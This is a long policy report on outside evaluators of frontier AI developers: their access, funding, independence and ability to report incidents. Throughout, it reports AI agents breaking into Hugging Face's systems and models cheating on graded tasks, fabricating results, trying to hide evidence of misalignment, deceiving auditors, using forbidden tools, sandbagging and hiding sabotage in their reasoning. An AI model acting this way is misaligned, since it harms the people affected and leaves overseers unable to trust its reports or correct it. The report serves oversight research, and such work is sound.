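# Outside evaluators of frontier AI companies: what they see, what they may say, and whether they could report incidents

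## Who the outside evaluators are and why their view matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outside evaluator is a government body or private organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its evidence. There are only a few, and the main ones are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two private organisations, METR and Apollo Research. They often test models before public release, and occasionally a developer lets them read its internal records or work in the company's offices.

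That access matters because much of what goes wrong with AI models happens out of public sight. An incident is an event in which a model, or the systems around it, caused or nearly caused harm or broke limits set by its operators. Incidents can happen during training, testing or internal use, which means the developer's own use of models, including models it never releases, for research, coding and testing. The evidence is then in the company's logs, which only its own staff can see. Most reporting rules do little about this because they rely on developers to report their own incidents, as California's law on frontier models and the European Union's AI Act do.

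The clearest recent case is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and data. Over several days in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems, coordinating through a message board that nobody had approved. The public learned on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion, but learned only on 21 July that the models were OpenAI's. Hugging Face had its own logs and a reason to speak. If the agents had broken the same rules without leaving OpenAI's network, no outsider would have had either. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI writes that its production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, and it lists the security of its research infrastructure first among its remedies. This suggests that OpenAI watched its released products more closely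 than its research systems.

Outside evaluators usually examine a model in a pre-release test, before the developer offers it to the public. Well before the Hugging Face attack, METR argued that this approach borrows too much from product safety tests, such as crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended while it is still in training or in use inside the company. METR accepted that pre-release tests are probably necessary, but it also wanted earlier testing, closer internal monitoring and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

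Apollo Research drew the same lesson from the attack itself. In a post of 29 September 2026, listed in its *Our blog*, it argued that tests of the final checkpoint (the finished version of a model) could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with the access of an employee. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in that proposal. Its conclusion about testing is harder to discount, because METR, which takes no fees from developers, had reached it independently of this case.

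### What evaluators see and what the public reads

Every outside evaluator sees at most some of what happens inside a developer, within limits it does not fully control. At the UK institute, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They had each model act as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, to imitate internal use. One of the four was a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Developers usually hide from users a model's raw chain of thought, which is the unedited text it produces while reasoning. The testers could read it for the Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

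Because of this difference, the same testers, running the same scenarios, had a weaker basis for judging one company's model than another's. Souly and colleagues also studied whether models can tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may act exactly like one that would behave well anyway, and the reasoning text is one of the few places where testers might be able to tell them apart.

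Most of what the public learns comes from documents that the developer writes or approves. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and risks, and GPT-5's includes a section on METR's evaluation. A risk report is a developer's argument about how dangerous its models and its use of them are. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, from the summer of 2025, is an early example, and METR published a review of it that October.

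Evaluators also publish their own reports, though the developer may first ask for redaction, the removal of non-public information. When a reader asked what had been removed from METR's report on GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), has a redaction summary statement on its first page, a note from the evaluator on whether the developer removed anything important to the report's conclusions. According to the note, OpenAI removed nothing important except what the report points out. Readers can't check this and have to rely on METR's reputation,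 because only METR and OpenAI know what was removed.

A reporting channel is a route by which knowledge of an incident passes from someone who saw it to an authority or the public. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) noted a lack of clear channels through which developers could share information with government, and suggested that the new institute might act as a "trusted intermediary". People who use a channel may lose their jobs or face a claim for breach of contract. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from such consequences. California, for instance, protects certain employees of frontier developers who take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general. An outside evaluator's position differs from an employee's, and depends heavily on what sort of body the evaluator is and who pays for it.

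### The two government institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release a model.

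The institute is large by the standards of the field. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put its staff in 2026 at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its government backing at £360 million. It also has standing with developers. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and held it back from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after the announcement. However, The New York Times noted that its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained and created. The institute also has no regulatory power, so it would lose its access to a developer that stopped cooperating.

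The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced the institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026, the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The center therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about its work use the more familiar abbreviation, CAISI.

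According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the center is a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director, and leading companies voluntarily work with it to evaluate their most capable models before release. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, among others. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which makes the center partly an advocate for the industry it tests.

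The center is short of money. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million, while IFP, a Washington think tank, put its operating budget at $15 million and called that inadequate. The British £360 million is not an annual figure, so the gap is smaller than the raw numbers suggest, but it is still wide. None of the six teams on the center's careers page was hiring at the end of September 2026. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center does still issue guidance. NIST has announced a set of the center's key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, stages that pre-release tests tend to miss.

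Developers can end the American center's access by withdrawing from voluntary agreements. The center is also exposed to pressure from the White House. Earlier in 2026 the administration asked the center's director, Collin Burns, to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which the administration was fighting in a legal dispute, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk summarised. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law to make the center a permanent unit of NIST. Britain treats ties to industry quite differently. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and dealt with the conflict of interest by selling his stake after he joined.

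### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. METR says donations pay for nearly all of its work. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is also an outside evaluator. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation.

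METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free model usage from them, and describes the amount as significant. This helps METR because tests of AI agents use a lot of computing, but a developer could withdraw the free usage along with access. Free usage is not equivalent to a fee, however, because METR could still pay its salaries if every developer stopped cooperating.

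Apollo Research, founded in 2023, specialises in studying scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. It operated under a nonprofit sponsor until January 2026, then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because it was difficult to meet demand at scale as a nonprofit, and announced a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y. Philanthropy still funds its governance work and some of its research. To protect its purpose, Apollo has reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first.

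Apollo Research states openly in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, declines other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes any staff member with a financial interest in the company under test. These rules are sensible, but Apollo published them two months before it announced its product business. It now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents, and is looking first for customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents. The published norms do not mention product sales to a developer whose models Apollo also evaluates. Evaluations have meanwhile dropped to Apollo's second priority, behind research into how scheming arises, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May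 2026* (2026).

Redwood Research and Irregular also come up repeatedly. Redwood, an AI safety research group, lent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR now lists him as staff. Irregular is a security company that developers pay to test models' hacking abilities.

"Contracted" can therefore mean different things. METR signs agreements with developers that govern access and confidentiality but involve no fee. Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices as a contractor engaged by METR. Of the organisations described here, developers pay only Apollo and Irregular.

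### Evaluators, auditors and inspectors

None of the four main evaluators has the legal power to enter a frontier developer's premises and demand its records without the developer's consent. A nuclear safety inspector can do this at a nuclear plant. News coverage often blurs this difference by borrowing titles from older professions. The New York Times called the British institute a mix of "weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers", which may be a fair description of its staff's skills but is misleading about their powers.

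The auditor of a company's accounts usually needs no power to force entry, but has a legal duty to state whether the accounts give a fair picture, and shareholders can read that opinion even if the managers dislike it. METR later wrote that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, and "we didn’t have any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about release, either. The testers of GPT-4 could not train the model further to see what it was capable of, and never had the version that OpenAI eventually released. METR's public reports since then go well beyond that early work, but it publishes them by agreement with the developer.

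Company auditors, like outside evaluators, are paid by the firms they examine. Apollo relies on this precedent when it says that evaluation should be modeled on larger, well-established industries. But a listed company that dismisses its auditor must hire another, and the law entitles the new auditor to see the books. In the United States, a developer that drops Apollo has no comparable federal obligation.

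There is still a good argument for giving outsiders as much access as an auditor would have. Developers hesitate to publish details of their training because competitors would read them, and the public has little reason to accept a developer's word without evidence. Apollo Research proposes that an independent third party examine the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Such a reviewer could also pool expertise across several companies, which no developer can do alone, though Apollo concedes that this works only if outside review becomes normal practice across the industry.

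## How government institutes gain and lose access

Neither government institute can demand a model, so each test depends on the developer providing one. The process has five steps: an agreement, a discussion of scope, delivery of the model, testing, and private feedback. The developer can hold something back at every step. Access can also depend on the White House, which in September 2026 asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute.

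### From agreement to feedback

The agreement is normally a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two sides intend to do but would be hard for either to enforce in court. Either side can decline to sign. Meta had not signed one with the US government by late June 2026, when the White House was publicly urging it to submit its models for review (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

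The two sides then settle which model the institute will test, which dangers it will test for, and what access it will have. The agreement's wording may leave much of this open. For example, the American center's early agreements promised access to "major new models", and the two sides could disagree about which models are major. A developer can also agree to a test but withhold something the testers want, such as the model's raw chain of thought.

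The developer chooses when to deliver the model and which version to provide. It also decides whether to remove the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A tester who asks a safeguarded model for help with a cyberattack may learn only that it refuses, not what it could do if someone got around the refusal. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. That is more access than ordinary customers get, but "frequently" implies that developers don't always provide it.

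The institute has the most control during testing, because it picks and runs the tests, but the developer still controls the connection to the model and could cut it. In the United States, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The British institute built Inspect, an open-source tool for running evaluations that several other national institutes now use.

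Finally, the institute tells the developer privately what it found. The developer may fix the problem, fix part of it or release the model unchanged. NIST calls the hoped-for result "voluntary product improvements". Such improvements happen. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. But neither institute can stop a release, and the public may never learn what the feedback was.

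### The American agreements

The American center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for any public account of the testing and left out the other frontier developers.

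The center filled much of the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before release, assessments after release and joint research, and they allow testing in classified facilities. By then the center had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were "ongoing" under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The change of government altered the terms without ending the access, which is some evidence that the arrangement is more durable than its legal basis suggests.

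NIST said in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that "remain unreleased". It did not break the figure down by company or say how long the evaluations took, so the total does not show how much the center saw in each one. A developer may already be using an unreleased model internally, and the center could test that model thoroughly without hearing of anything that had gone wrong during that use.

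### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

A month after these agreements, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a separate route for models with strong hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit such models to the government.

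The framework invites a developer to do the following:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

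The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Industry had some influence on it. An earlier draft, from May, allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The center that signed the May agreements has only a minor role under the order, which puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. They must consult other offices, including NIST, the center's parent agency, and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers. NIST had just described the center as the industry's main point of contact for testing,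 so a developer whose model was strong at hacking now had at least two government bodies to approach.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and take no money from the developers. The proposal would probably improve the assessments, but the extra check would take time, and the window is only 30 days.

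Two limits matter more for learning about incidents. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that deceives its operators or sabotages research falls outside the framework unless its cyber capabilities also meet the threshold. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so they never begin for a model the developer intends to keep for internal use. The developer could still ask for a determination while the model is under development, but it has little reason to. The center's own agreements seem to go further in covering internal models, given its tests of unreleased models.

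On 3 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, a White House official announced that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline. The administration invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

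CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the document more than a month later. The order that commissioned the framework is therefore the main public source on what developers are asked to do under it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies have added conditions since.

### How voluntary the American system is

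The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. These concerns are reasonable in principle, but a developer considering refusal in the summer of 2026 had to weigh what else the administration might do.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had already imposed an export ban on Anthropic's Mythos generation of that summer, after the Department of Commerce raised concerns that users could bypass a model's safeguards. The administration later lifted the ban. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of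 its strongest cybersecurity model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) called this vetting unprecedented.

The testing is voluntary, but the government that does it can penalize companies that refuse, which probably gets it access to more models than the order alone would. The American center's access therefore depends on the White House's wishes at least as much as on the companies' goodwill. An administration that lost interest could let the access lapse, and no law would require anyone to restore it.

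### British access and the dispute of September 2026

Britain has voluntary agreements with AI companies but lacks the power to back them up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given the UK AI Security Institute models before release, and Microsoft reached an agreement with it in May 2026. The institute has also signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, according to its website. But most of the companies it depends on are American, and the British government cannot threaten them with an export ban.

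In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the UK institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad. That same week, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The Cabinet Office responded only that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

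When Anthropic bypassed UK safety review, it looked at first like one company's decision. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI. Events two weeks later gave those fears more support. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September, Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

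A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the administration wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners, and the developers were American companies. The security argument has some merit. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them becomes more dangerous as more people gain access to it, and the June order had already given the government access before trusted partners. But the order does not mention foreign testers, and a government institute that had handled unreleased models for years was not the most likely source of a leak.

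The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the British having tested Astra only three weeks earlier. US agencies may have finished with Astra early, or the policy may have been less settled than the official suggested.

Anthropic appears to have complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September releases as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. It is less clear whether OpenAI complied. The company declined to comment. Kelly reported that the institute would not get to test OpenAI's new models either, but based this on Politico's account of the request, not on confirmation from OpenAI.

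What the institute lost depended on the model. Once a model is on general sale, British testers can use it as any customer would, so with Opus 5.5 they mainly lost time and special access. Mythos 5.1 itself was not available in Britain. However, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let the company offer it to all users. British testers could therefore still examine the model with safeguards, as Fable 5.1, but the safeguards would interfere with measuring the hacking abilities that most needed testing.

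### The reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and that American developers could again share unreleased models with the UK institute. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the report and listed Google DeepMind alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies concerned, which suggests that the original request may have covered more companies than Politico reported. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

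Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released without British testing at least five weeks before the reversal. Gaps this long matter because developers release models so often. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, about two months after Mythos 5.1.

The institute lost access at the request of a third party, and the companies had more to fear from that party than from Britain. Nobody reported a quarrel between the institute and either company, and Anthropic's chief executive was calling on governments that same month to "pace the frontier". The episode weakens a common defence of voluntary access, that developers have good reasons to keep cooperating. Developers may get free expert testing and some credit for openness, and dropping out may make them look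 as if they have something to hide, but these incentives did not preserve the institute's access.

The British institute had no contract or statute to rely on, and quickly regained its access through a minister's lobbying. An institute that owes its access to a diplomatic favour has a reason to be careful about how it uses that access. If its testers found evidence of a serious incident at an American developer, and neither the company nor the White House wanted it known, disclosing it could lose the institute its access to the next model. There is no evidence that the institute has ever kept quiet for this reason, but the incentive is easier to see now than before September.

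### Would a law help?

Giving the UK institute a legal right to test models would take an act of Parliament. The idea was already being discussed before the dispute, and a minister gave evidence to Parliament on possible legislation in July 2026. Narayan was due to warn in a speech on 12 October, the day after the reversal became public, that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

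The measures attached to that speech were more modest. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. A power company would have to report an attack by an AI agent on its systems, but the agent's developer would have no new duty to let anyone test the agent.

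A more drastic proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor and restrict its possible precursors. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel put it forward. It is a private member's bill, not a government one, and such bills rarely become law without government support.

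Even a well-drafted testing law would have trouble with a case like Mythos 5.1. The obvious way for Britain to bind an American company is to make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos there. A law could try to reach Mythos through Fable by requiring developers to submit versions of the models they sell without the safeguards. But if Washington had forbidden Anthropic to share that version, the company would have had to disobey one of the two governments, and it would surely have obeyed Washington. A law would do more good in ordinary cases. It would stop a developer from quietly dropping out of testing for commercial reasons, and it would give the institute a legal basis, rather than just goodwill, for seeking a fuller view of a model.

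American law could settle more about access, because most of the leading developers are subject to it. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require pre-release evaluation of certain models. The Service also suggests that Congress consider whether the voluntary approach is still enough.

In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri advised the British institute to depend less on early access. They recommended that it help build up a British industry of AI testing firms, set the requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and do more research on tracing what AI agents have done and who controls them. This is a sensible precaution for an institute that could lose its main source of material again at short notice. It would not replace early access, though, because a London testing firm has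 even less claim to an unreleased American model than the British government does.

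## What a pre-release test shows and misses

What testers can learn from a pre-release test depends on which version of the model they test, how long they have access and how much of its internal workings they can see. They usually test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in its training, which may be the version the developer will release or an earlier one. They usually access it through an API, a connection to the model running on the developer's computers, and see only what the developer has chosen to expose.

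METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for only 10 business days. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from its first year, describes how long different kinds of tests take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests that add manual work, such as looking for new ways to attack the model, take one to two weeks. The deepest tests can take several weeks, because experts probe the model at length and researchers may measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Ten business days is therefore enough for tests that add manual work, but probably not for the deepest tests.

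### Kinds of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sorts access into seven kinds and three levels. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works. White-box access gives access to everything, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which anyone would need to copy it.

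| Kind of access | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Final answers, refusals | Raw chain of thought, the model's scores for each possible next word | Raw internal signals |
| Reading its internals | None | Selected internal signals, some facts about its design | All weights and the full design |
| Changing its internals | None | Further training on the evaluator's own data | Any change |
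| Configuration | Basic documentation | The developer's standing instructions to the model | All settings, including those used for customers |
| Training and test data | Minimal documentation | Summary data, results of the developer's tests | Full training data, the developer's analysis of threats |
| Tools and connections | Basic API | Running code, wider API access | Full infrastructure |
| Computing hardware | None | Server configuration | Full specifications |

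The RUSI report also has a matrix that rates how much each kind of access would help someone steal or misuse the model. Querying the model gets a high rating only for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. Reading its internals gets a high rating for theft and accidental leaks. Changing the internals gets a high rating for tampering, jailbreaks, real-world harm and access that outlasts the test. These ratings help explain why developers usually offer an API and little more. Even API access carries risk. METR's *Updates* lists the theft of one of its API keys earlier in 2026, though the key gave access only to public models.

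The matrix covers only the security risks of granting access, so it isn't enough to decide how much access an evaluator should get. Hurel and colleagues do say that white-box access probably allows the most accurate assessment of a model's risks. They excluded government regulators from their study, and Google supported the project.

The scheme has a larger gap for learning about incidents, because none of its seven kinds of access covers the developer's staff or the logs of what its models have done. An evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still not know that the model had broken into another system during training.

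### METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. According to R&D World, a trade publication, OpenAI began offering the model to "trusted partners" the same day. The general release followed on 9 July. METR had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its written answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR did not state how long it had the model.

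The main test was meant to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes successfully half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR treated the cheating. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

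METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The test alone could not support this conclusion, so METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

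OpenAI's own system card acknowledges that Sol cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. METR's standard setup detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model, a comparison that OpenAI could not easily have made. METR also showed how much the cheating distorted a widely used measure of AI progress.

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 that September through API access, using five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Task scores can help answer the first question, but they could not settle the second without information from inside the company.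 METR did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR drafted the summary of its own test, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR's website has the same text, so readers learned little or nothing from METR beyond what Anthropic published.

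### Tests for sabotage and scheming

The UK institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, examines what models tend to do rather than how capable they are. It covers four Claude models, two of which (Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7) the institute tested as pre-release snapshots. The institute does not state how long it had access to the snapshots. The test built on the simulated AI company described earlier, now with 297 scenarios that varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work would threaten the model's own continued operation. In each scenario the model carried out a whole research task without human help. Another model then graded the record for sabotage, and people reviewed the grades.

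None of the four models sabotaged research unprompted. The grading model flagged a few cases, but on review these were grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often refused.

In a harder version of the test, the institute had a separate model produce realistic records of an agent sabotaging research. It cut the records off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. A well-behaved model should notice the sabotage and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never.

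Mythos Preview also hid what it was doing more often. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its reasoning disagreed with its visible output 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why. Testers could find this only by reading the raw chain of thought, because the visible output presented the work as harmless. Souly and colleagues could not have measured this in GPT-5, because OpenAI had not given them its reasoning.

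A model rarely inherits a half-finished act of sabotage, so this test is weaker evidence about normal use than the unprompted one. But AISI points out that a company using several models might have one take over a task from another. Developers increasingly run agents in teams, so the situation is less artificial than it sounds.

Apollo Research looks for similar behaviour in OpenAI's models. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a pre-release test in which GPT-5 deceived people, though less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid a regulatory violation, or used tools that it had explicitly promised never to use. It also sometimes did badly on a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, to avoid losing abilities that it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that Apollo wrote into the model's instructions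 significantly affected how much it deceived, so these results show what GPT-5 would do under certain instructions and are a poor guide to how often it deceives ordinary users. Apollo's post analyses the deception in more depth than its contribution to OpenAI's system card did.

Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Scheming research* reports that, overall, there was no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. This result is reassuring only to the extent that those models were safe.

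### A sample of behaviour, not a record of events

In all of these tests, the testers put a model into situations they chose and observe what it does. This can reveal a tendency, but not what the model did before the testers received it. METR learned about past incidents involving Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, because OpenAI had caught them while monitoring internal use and chose to share them. METR's software tasks would not have shown that these incidents had happened.

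Tests are also bad at finding rare behaviour, so a model can show no sabotage in a few hundred scenarios and still cause regular incidents inside a company. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of its research tasks. It would have about a one in twenty chance of sabotaging none of 297 independent trials. If a company's agents carried out 10,000 such tasks a month, they would sabotage about 100 of them. This is a rough calculation, since a clean result is more convincing if each scenario is run several times and less convincing if the scenarios resemble each other.

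Developers can measure much rarer behaviour because they have their users' data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use of their data, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. An outside evaluator that looked at 297 typical replies would have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of seeing even one violation. It could do much better with the same conversations, but none of the tests described above appears to have included such access.

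### The version tested and the version in use

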